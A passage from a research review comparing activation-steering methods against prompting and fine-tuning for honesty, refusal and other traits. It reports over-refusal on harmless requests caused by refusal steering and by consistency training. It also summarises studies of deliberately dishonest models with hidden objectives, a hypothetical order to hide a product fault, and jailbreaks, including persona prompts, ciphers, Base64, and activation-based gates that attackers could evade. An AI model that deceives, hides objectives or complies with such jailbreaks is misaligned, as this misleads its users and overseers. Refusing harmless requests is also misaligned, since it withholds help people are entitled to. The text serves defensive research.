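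In a second experiment, which steered a model away from bananas, uniform steering at a strength of 1 left bananas in a story about a monkey and turned the opening of a fairy tale into a remark about programming. With DSAS at a strength of 2, the model still wrote a fairy tale. The monkey story no longer mentioned bananas, but it described the monkey as living in a text file. A gate protects text that doesn't need steering, but strong steering can still damage the text that does.

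The method also requires that a linear classifier can separate the activations of the two kinds of text. If it can't, g will stay near 0.5 for every token, which amounts to uniform steering at half strength.

### Setting a floor instead of adding a fixed amount

An engineer can also choose a minimum level of a trait and add only what is missing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call this activation capping. Their direction, v, runs from the average activation of a model playing other characters, such as a ghost or a pirate, to the average activation of the same model answering as its usual assistant. At each capped layer,

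h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h·v is the activation's position along v (taking v to have length 1) and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and an activation is at 3, the formula adds 2 units of v. An activation at 7 stays where it is. StMP, at the strength used for honesty, moves tokens well past its boundary, whereas capping stops at the floor.

Capping a single layer had too little effect, so Lu and colleagues tried different floors and ranges of layers. The best floor was the 25th percentile of positions in 912,000 sample answers. They applied it at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and at layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

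Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a compliant persona. It did not lower performance on IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro or EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% cut about 26% to 35% would still succeed.

Capping also helped in long conversations. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, the model hedged its claims about consciousness and didn't encourage the delusion.

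The capability result probably makes capping look slightly less damaging than it is. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using scores on these same tests, and they added up the changes across the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. They compared the capped models with unsteered ones, so the result doesn't show how much better capping is than uniform steering that prevents as much harm.

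The axis measures distance from the usual assistant, not harmfulness. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon role led to more harmful answers. Capping may therefore fail to prevent harmful advice that the model gives in its normal voice, and it may interfere with harmless role-play. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the assistant, but none of the four benchmarks tests creative writing.

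### Leaving ordinary inputs untouched by construction

AlphaSteer computes the steering vector from the activation itself, in a way that should give almost nothing for an ordinary prompt:

h′ = h + strength × Δ̃Ph

P and Δ̃ are matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. P removes the part of the activation that lies in directions ordinary prompts use, leaving only the part in the remaining directions, called the null space of the ordinary activations. Sheng and colleagues then fit Δ̃ so that it turns what remains of a harmful prompt's activation into the refusal vector.

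Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the ordinary prompts in the sample give (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The third number is zero in both, so P sets the first two numbers to zero and keeps the third. A harmful prompt gives (2, 2, 1), which P reduces to (0, 0, 1). Δ̃ has to turn this into the refusal vector, (1, 0, 2), and can do so by multiplying that vector by the third number.

| Prompt (invented data) | Activation | After P | Vector added at strength 1 |
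|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in the sample | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful, in the sample | (2, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Ordinary, but unlike the sample | (1, 2, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| Harmful, but disguised | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The guarantee covers only ordinary prompts whose activations lie in the same directions as the sample's. Steering can still change the activations for unfamiliar kinds of harmless text, and it doesn't affect a jailbreak whose activations stay within those directions.

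Real activations rarely leave a direction completely unused. Sheng and colleagues therefore measure how much the ordinary prompts use each direction, rank the directions by use, and treat a fixed percentage at the bottom as unused. This makes the constraint approximate, so steering slightly changes the activations even on familiar prompts.

They compared AlphaSteer with uniform refusal steering on seven kinds of jailbreak, the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions of XSTest, and GSM8K:

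| Model and steering | Jailbreaks resisted | XSTest questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 48% | 92% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uniform | 100% | 4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 21% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uniform | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 25% | 82% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B, uniform | 99% | 6% | 0% |
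| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% | 79% |

Uniform steering looks especially bad here because it was used at a strength that blocked nearly everything, and a weaker setting would have done less damage. But AlphaSteer's advantage doesn't depend on that one strength. As Sheng and colleagues increased the strength, benchmark scores stayed level under AlphaSteer but fell under the other steering methods as more attacks failed. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped only 63% of jailbreaks that hide the request in a cipher. Sheng and colleagues haven't established whether it works on reasoning models.

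### What a gate can miss

CAST, DSAS, capping and AlphaSteer all use the model's activations to decide how strongly to steer, so their performance depends on how accurately they read those activations. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tested a simple classifier at layer 20 of Llama 2 7B Chat. It wrongly flagged 20% of the ordinary questions in MT-Bench as unsafe, and it flagged only 67% of the prompts in a set meant to provoke bad behaviour. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, flagged none of the ordinary questions and 70% of the provocative prompts. Some of the misses are debatable, since the set included requests such as fiction about a crime. Running Llama Guard 2 alongside the chat model roughly doubled the number of parameters in memory.

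Jailbreaks are a particular problem for gates that read activations. Goyal and Daumé III found that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations toward those of harmless requests, so a prompt that gets past the model's own refusal may also get past the gate. AlphaSteer did well against seven published kinds of attack, but an attacker who knows about a gate could write prompts to avoid it. Stickland and colleagues leave attacks on the classifier to future work.

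### Turning the activation instead of lengthening it

Gates reduce how often the model is steered, but not how strongly. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activation within a fixed plane instead of adding a vector to it, so the activation's length stays the same and strong steering can't overwhelm the rest of its content.

One axis of the plane, b₁, is the refusal direction. The other, b₂, comes from the main way in which refusal directions differ between layers. To turn an activation to an angle θ, Vu and Nguyen remove the part of it that lies in the plane and put back a part of the same length at the new angle:

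h′ = h − p + |p| × (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

where p is the part of h in the plane. Suppose the plane covers the first two numbers of the activation (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. The part in the plane is (3, 4, 0), with length 5, so turning it to 0° gives (5, 0, 12). The length is still 13, and the third number hasn't changed. Adding the vector (39, 0, 0) and then scaling the result back to length 13 would shrink the third number from 12 to 3.6.

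Vu and Nguyen also tested an adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point toward refusal. In six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they rotated these activations through a full circle in steps of 10°. When asked for a hoax website, Qwen2.5-7B refused at 20°, complied directly at 200° and offered a harmless alternative at 300°. Scores on six benchmarks of 100 questions each mostly stayed close to normal at every angle.

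The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores fell on all six benchmarks between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen suggest that the plane also contains some other feature, and that smaller models are more prone to such overlap because they have less room to keep features apart. Math scores fell partly because the strict grader often rejected correct answers that were in the wrong format. If the 3B model's angles correspond to those of the 7B model, the range where scores fell lies mostly on the compliance side and would matter less when steering toward refusal.

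Without the adaptive rule, both 3B models wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Qwen sometimes put Chinese refusals in its answers to English prompts. The larger models stayed coherent throughout.

Rotation does little damage partly because it can change an activation only by a limited amount. It redirects only the part of the activation that lies in the rotation plane, so an activation with a small component there hardly changes. This may be why Gemma-2-9B responded least of the six models.

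### Choosing the least disruptive push

Many different activations contain the same amount of a trait, and some of them disturb the model less than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn the choice into an optimisation problem. Their method, COAST, first scales the activation h to length 1 and then looks for the new activation x that solves

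minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to |x| = 1 and d·x = α

The direction d, also of length 1, represents the trait, and α is the required cosine similarity with d. Σ is a matrix computed from the model's activations on a sample of text, and it penalizes movement more in directions that the model uses heavily. After solving the problem, COAST restores the original length.

For example, let d be (1, 0, 0), h be (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α be 0.6, and suppose that Σ makes the penalty for movement along the second axis nine times as large as along the third. Slerp, the standard way to rotate one vector straight toward another, gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). COAST gives about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which keeps the second number closer to its original value but changes the third more. Excluding the penalty along d, which is the same for both methods, the total penalty is 0.155 for Slerp and 0.065 for COAST. If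 movement in every direction had the same penalty, the two methods would give the same result.

The main experiments steered four models away from harmlessness and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. At equal rates of compliance, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than simple vector addition. On Gemma-2-9B, vector addition lowered performance by 10% to 20% once compliance reached 30% to 40%, while angular steering preserved performance but produced less than 10% compliance. COAST ran 0.9% to 4% slower than the unsteered model.

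Most of this advantage seems to come from keeping the length constant, because Slerp did almost as well. Averaged over a range of steering strengths, the two methods differed by at most 2.1 percentage points in compliance and 0.3 in accuracy, and each was ahead in some models. COAST's clearest benefit was on math problems, where it scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than Slerp in all four models.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the quantity COAST minimises rises, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But they varied the steering strength, and stronger steering increases any measure of distance while lowering accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that Σ is a better guide to damage than plain distance. Σ could also be misleading if it is computed from the wrong texts. A direction that matters only for medical questions would look safe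 to disturb if the sample contained little medical text, so the sample should include the kinds of text the model will handle.

### Training the model to tolerate the push

Stickland and colleagues left the steering vector as it was and changed the model. In their method, KL-then-steer, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary questions while adding randomly chosen vectors at random strengths, and trained it to minimise

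KL(steered model ‖ original model)

The model thus learned to answer ordinary questions the same way with steering as without it. This could have made steering ineffective on all prompts, but the vectors still worked on jailbreaks, probably because jailbreaks differ from the training questions.

The table compares the two models at the same steering strengths. MT-Bench scores are out of 10. The attack starts the model's reply with the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

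| Strength | MT-Bench, original model | MT-Bench, trained model | Attack success, original model | Attack success, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 86% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 74% | 74% |

At a strength of 0.5, training recovered most of the lost helpfulness, but the attack still worked almost every time. At 0.75, both models resisted the attack equally well, but training recovered only about a quarter of the lost helpfulness.

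The paper's best-known result, 44% fewer successful jailbreaks with almost no loss of helpfulness, comes from combining this method with a separate round of fine-tuning for harmlessness. But the paper's main table shows a smaller reduction for the combination, from 20.3% to 13.5%, or about a third. Fine-tuning alone lowered the rate to 14.3%.

When Stickland and colleagues steered the trained model against sycophancy, using a vector the training wasn't designed for, it lost less accuracy than the original model did. But like preventative steering, this approach requires a training run, which steering normally avoids.

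### When rival researchers run the tests

The developers of each method ran most of these tests themselves, at settings they chose. Some of the methods do less well in comparisons by other researchers, as they did when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared DSAS with CAST and AlphaSteer. The table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached within the same limits on perplexity and MMLU loss:

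| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Uniform, mean-difference vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Mean-difference vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

AlphaSteer did worse than uniform steering on two of the three models, and CAST did much worse on Gemma. One likely reason for AlphaSteer's results is that it had only a few dozen sentences to train on, while its matrix has nearly 17 million entries per layer for activations of 4,096 numbers. CAST kept MMLU scores within 2 points of normal in this comparison, although it had scored zero on mathematics in the AlphaSteer paper. These researchers were also testing rivals to their own method, so rankings by researchers without a competing method would be better evidence.

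None of the methods in this section has gone through a procedure as strict as Raj's, which tests each chosen setting on new questions.

The measured damage also depends on the benchmark. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested several lightweight interventions against misuse and found little or no loss on MMLU and GSM8K, the two tests that studies of gentler steering use most. But the same interventions lowered pass rates on programming and on tasks that require calling external tools. A variant built on ReLU, a function that outputs zero for any negative input, avoided much of that loss. At the default strength, the interventions that increased refusals also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

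## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An engineer who wants a more honest or more cautious model can often just ask for one in the prompt. Prompting doesn't require access to activations, contrasting examples or a search for a layer, and it works on models available only through a web service. Fine-tuning requires a training run, but afterwards there is no vector to add or strength to choose. Steering is worth using only if it does something these methods can't, or does it with less damage to capability or coherence.

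AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, compared the three approaches on 500 target concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat steering. AxBench scored how strongly answers expressed the target concept, whether they were fluent, and whether they addressed the instruction. It did not measure how each approach affected knowledge or safety.

### SteerScope's 23 methods

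Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, widened the comparison in October 2026 with a test suite called SteerScope. They put 23 methods through 15 metrics on two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For the prompting baseline, another model wrote a short instruction for each target, telling Gemma to bring that concept into its answers. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the user's request and for fluency. On English requests, the smaller model's average scores changed like this:

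| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |

The mean-difference vector had a third of the prompt's effect but reduced relevance more than twice as much and fluency nearly 19 times as much. A-PSR adds a learned vector at every layer and uses the activations to set the strength for each token. It had a stronger effect than the prompt but reduced relevance more than four times as much. It is trained using the same written instructions as the prompting baseline, so in effect it imitates the prompt with adjustable strength.

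By AxBench's standard, A-PSR wins. AxBench combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which rose by 0.95 with A-PSR and by 0.84 with the prompt. But Yang and colleagues also measured nine other side effects: scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA, IFEval, mathematics and language understanding, two kinds of social bias, successful jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests. They averaged the damage over all eleven:

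composite side effect = average of (score lost ÷ range of the scale)

A-PSR's loss of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 2 counts as 0.24 in this average. At its chosen strength, its composite side effect was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one, so metrics worsened on average by 11% and 12% of their ranges. On both models, every steering method with a stronger effect than the prompt also had larger side effects.

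Giving all eleven metrics equal weight is an arbitrary choice, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the result with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, that figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. An engineer who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

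Fine-tuning didn't beat prompting either. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, gained 1.078 on the smaller model, slightly more than the prompt, but lost nearly three times as much relevance. On the larger model it gained less than the prompt (0.819 against 1.084) and lost about five times as much relevance.

### Ordinary concepts, steered at layer 20

SteerScope's concepts come from a list of autoencoder features and are mostly ordinary topics or patterns in text, code and mathematics, rather than honesty or harmlessness. Gemma was instructed to mention the concept even if doing so didn't answer the question, and another model wrote the training examples under similar instructions. Some loss of relevance therefore comes from following the instructions. A model can answer honestly without going off topic, so SteerScope's figures may overstate how much relevance an honesty vector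 would lose.

The setup may also have put the mean-difference vector at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 with every single-layer method because the developers of three learned methods had used that layer. Layer 20 is 48% of the way through the larger model but 77% of the way through the smaller one, well past the range that worked for behaviours in most of Raj's models. The mean-difference vector gained more on the larger model (0.457) but still did far worse than the prompt.

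Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. On the smaller model, some vectors raised MMLU accuracy at low strength, and the gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. Random noise should do about the same harm in both directions, so this result supports the earlier suggestion that some vectors contain something useful for the exam.

Side effects also grew when users wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. The mean-difference vector had almost exactly the same effect on the smaller model as in English, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.265 to 0.606 and its loss of fluency from 0.260 to 0.578. The prompt's loss of relevance also rose, but only to 0.197. Testing a vector only in English could therefore miss more than half of the damage.

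Prompting also needs no training examples. Yang and colleagues tested the other methods with 24 training examples per concept instead of 144. With the smaller set, the mean-difference vector raised the larger model's combined score by only 0.21 and LoRA raised it by 0.09, compared with 1.06 for the prompt.

### When the model has to reason before answering

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) steered behaviour instead of topics. They used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool to steer toward 14 ways of answering, including humorous, concise, empathetic and misleading. Given a request in plain words, Auto Steer writes examples with and without the behaviour, finds autoencoder features that tell them apart, and sets new values for those features. For comparison, Sprejer and colleagues put the same request in the prompt.

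Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, writing out their reasoning before choosing an option. A judge model scored the text from 1 to 5 for behaviour and for coherence.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
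| Llama 3.3 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer scored higher than prompting on behaviour, with 3.33 against 2.98 on the 8B model. But its MMLU accuracy was lower, at 46% against 66% for prompting on the 8B model and 73% against 87% on the 70B model. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour being steered. Steering the 8B model to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering it to be educational and accessible reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing.

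These losses look inconsistent with the results of Izawa and colleagues, whose steered models kept their MMLU scores even as their free text became incoherent. The likely reason is that Sprejer and colleagues asked for written reasoning. A model that reasons for several sentences can become incoherent before it answers, unlike one that only picks a letter. Sprejer and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if the model never gave it in the required format, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. MMLU is therefore a much better test of a steered model when the model has to write out its reasoning.

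This comparison makes prompting look slightly better than it should. Prompting preserved accuracy on the 70B model, but it barely changed the model's behaviour, raising the behaviour score by only 0.02. Sprejer and colleagues also tested Auto Steer only at the vendor's default strength. A weaker setting might have matched the prompt's small effect with much less damage.

### Dispositions are easier to steer than knowledge

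Whether steering can match a prompt depends partly on what the engineer wants to change. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the two on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Their study includes the experiment with coefficients from 1 to 20 described earlier under the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, with these averages for four of the five categories:

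| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can change a model's tendencies but can't supply the facts needed to impersonate Marie Curie. Honesty and caution seem closer to tendencies, which is encouraging for steering toward them. However, the second row measures how effectively steering made the model behave worse. Steering beat prompting by more than 60 points at inducing hallucination, perhaps because a chat model resists a request to make things up.

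Steering averaged much lower than prompting on both coherence (49.3 versus about 88) and relevance (44.0 versus around 80). These averages cover all trials, and if they include the highest coefficients, where coherence fell nearly to zero, they exaggerate the damage at a sensible strength. Bas and Novak also steered every behaviour at layer 15.

### One fixed setting under stress

A deployed vector has to work at one strength on whatever users type. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested this by choosing a strength on separate questions and keeping it for everything that followed. Unlike Raj's selection under a capability limit, theirs looked only for the strongest effect on behaviour. Each method then had to pass three tests:

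1. Change the behaviour enough, and consistently enough, on ordinary multiple-choice questions.
2. Preserve accuracy on MMLU and three other benchmarks.
3. Keep its effect when the prompt changes, for example when it assigns the model a role or encodes the question in Base64, a scheme that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

The refusal results cover two kinds of steering vector on four models, and no combination passed the first of the three tests. Mean-difference vectors passed the capability test on all four models, while vectors built with the method from *Inference-Time Intervention* failed it on all four.

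The third test is harder to interpret because its result depends on the starting probability. It divides the probability of the wanted answer under stress by the probability on ordinary questions, and the lowest ratio determines whether the model passes. With the mean-difference vector on Llama 2 7B Chat, the probability fell from 0.77 to 0.51 under Base64, so the model kept 66% and failed. Gemma 7B fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so it kept 83% and passed, although its final probability was lower.

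A model guessing between two options would also score near 0.5. A small model from 2023 may be unable to read Base64, and steering can't help if the model doesn't understand the request. Assigning the model a role did less harm and sometimes increased refusals. Ding and colleagues didn't include a prompting baseline, so their results don't show whether an instruction to refuse would have worked any better.

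### Anthropic's test on deliberately dishonest models

The most relevant comparison for honesty is a November 2025 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which examined ways to get honest answers from models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, the study covered 32 models with different forms of dishonesty, which gave honest answers 27% of the time on average.

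Fine-tuning improved honesty the most. Anthropic trained the models to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception, using data unrelated to the test scenarios, and honesty rose to 52%. Combining this training with certain prompts raised honesty to 65%. Honesty steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning, as did more elaborate techniques such as fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model.

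*Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering*, a July 2026 post about the StTP and StMP experiments, estimates that Anthropic's steering reduced dishonesty by about 15%. By the same measure, fine-tuning cut the rate of dishonest answers by about a third, from 73% to 48%, and fine-tuning with prompts cut it by about half. The best combination still left the models dishonest 35% of the time.

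Simple methods also did well when Anthropic looked for ways to detect lies. Asking a model whether its own statement was true scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method, asking a model fine-tuned for honesty the same question, scored 0.88.

### Was the vector at fault?

The July 2026 post disputes the conclusion that steering is weak. It attributes the poor results in AxBench and Anthropic's study largely to two avoidable mistakes: using contrasting examples that capture the trait poorly and steering at the wrong layer. In its experiments, the best layer for honesty was about 30% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B but 50% of the way through Qwen3.6-27B, so a layer that works well in one model can work poorly in another.

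On AuditBench, the new vector and the gated methods exposed more than twice as many hidden behaviours as the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. This is the best evidence that a bad honesty vector can make steering look useless. But the new methods may have differed from the original tool in their examples, layer and gating, so the result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

The post's main result, a 60% cut in dishonesty on MASK, isn't comparable with the smaller cut that fine-tuning achieved in Anthropic's study. The post tested an ordinary Llama model under pressure, whereas Anthropic's models were deliberately made dishonest, and that kind of dishonesty may be harder to correct. A fair test would compare the new vector, an honesty prompt and honesty fine-tuning on the same models.

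The reply also addresses only half of the criticism. Yang and colleagues and Sprejer and colleagues both found steering methods with a strong effect, but objected to the side effects. A better vector might need less strength and so do less harm. Even so, the new honesty vector made Llama-3.3-70B's answers much worse with every method except StMP, which restored the least honesty.

### What steering offers that a prompt may not

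A prompt works only if the model follows it, and someone else may control the rest of the prompt. For example, a company that hosts an open model may let customers write their own system prompts, and a customer may order the model to hide a product fault. An added request for honesty would conflict with that order. Steering does not depend on the model following a request, and Herbster and colleagues used it to restore much of a model's honesty under orders of this kind.

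Fine-tuning can also make a model resist hostile prompts, since Anthropic's honesty training used prompts that encouraged deception. Steering's advantage over fine-tuning is convenience. An engineer can switch it off for a single request, and a vector from a trusted model may keep working after someone fine-tunes that model. The July 2026 post gives about a 60% chance that such vectors survive realistic amounts of further training.

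Steering's other advantage is its adjustable strength, which Yang and colleagues consider useful for reaching stronger effects than a prompt provides. An engineer can also adjust a prompt by rewording it, but only in rough steps. On the larger Gemma model, replacing the tailored instruction with a blunt order to include the concept, even if the answer made no sense, raised the gain from 1.084 to 1.453 and the loss of relevance from 0.038 to 0.514. A-PSR gained slightly less, 1.410, but lost only 0.198 of relevance, so steering can preserve more relevance when someone needs a very strong effect.

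Weight changes can also be adjustable. According to the November 2025 digest, *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning a model once toward a trait and once toward its opposite, then using the difference between the two sets of weight changes to steer the model. When used to reduce sycophancy, this method raised the share of correct answers under misleading cues from 66% to 76% without reducing ordinary accuracy, while activation steering with a similar effect lowered accuracy.

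Fine-tuning also has side effects. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Google researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond the same way to a harmful request whether or not it was wrapped in a jailbreak. Jailbreak success fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model then answered only about 75% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 95%. Refusal vectors cause the same kind of over-refusal.

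### Does combining them help?

Adding steering to a prompt can strengthen the behaviour, but it can still reduce accuracy or coherence. In Sprejer and colleagues' tests on the 8B model, the combination had the strongest effect on behaviour, but accuracy was 13 points lower than with the prompt alone. On the 70B model, the combination was more accurate and coherent than steering alone but had a weaker effect on behaviour. Compared with the prompt alone, it raised the behaviour score by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy by 8 points. Izawa and colleagues found a worse trade-off when they steered a model toward humour on top of a prompt to be funny, since its answers became barely funnier and much less coherent.

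Both experiments used fairly strong steering. Much weaker steering might offer a better tradeoff when added to a prompt that already produces most of the desired behavior. To test this, an engineer needs to compare the combination with the prompt alone, because any difference from the unmodified model would include the prompt's effect. There is better evidence for combining fine-tuning with prompting, which raised honesty more than fine-tuning alone in Anthropic's study.

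### Small models and missing frontier results

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small and old by current standards. SteerScope used models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters. Bas and Novak used an 8-billion-parameter model, also from 2024, and half of the models in FaithSteer-BENCH are Llama 2 models from 2023. The largest model of known size in these comparisons is Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024. The digest doesn't name the models in Anthropic's study.

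Measured results on large commercial models are scarce. Anthropic's 2024 experiment with bias features used Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old. Fine-tuning has somewhat newer results, including some on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Spilling the Beans* trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. When questioned, the trained model revealed hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, up from zero. The training changed only what the model admitted, and the model could still pursue the objective.

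Larger models seem to tolerate steering better, but prompting also improves with size. From the smaller Gemma model to the larger, the loss of relevance fell from 0.484 to 0.198 with A-PSR and from 0.111 to 0.038 with the prompt, so A-PSR still lost about five times as much on the larger model. Two sizes are too few to project the trend to a frontier model. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. The July 2026 post tested honesty steering only on models that use all their weights, and lists transfer to mixtures of experts as an open question.
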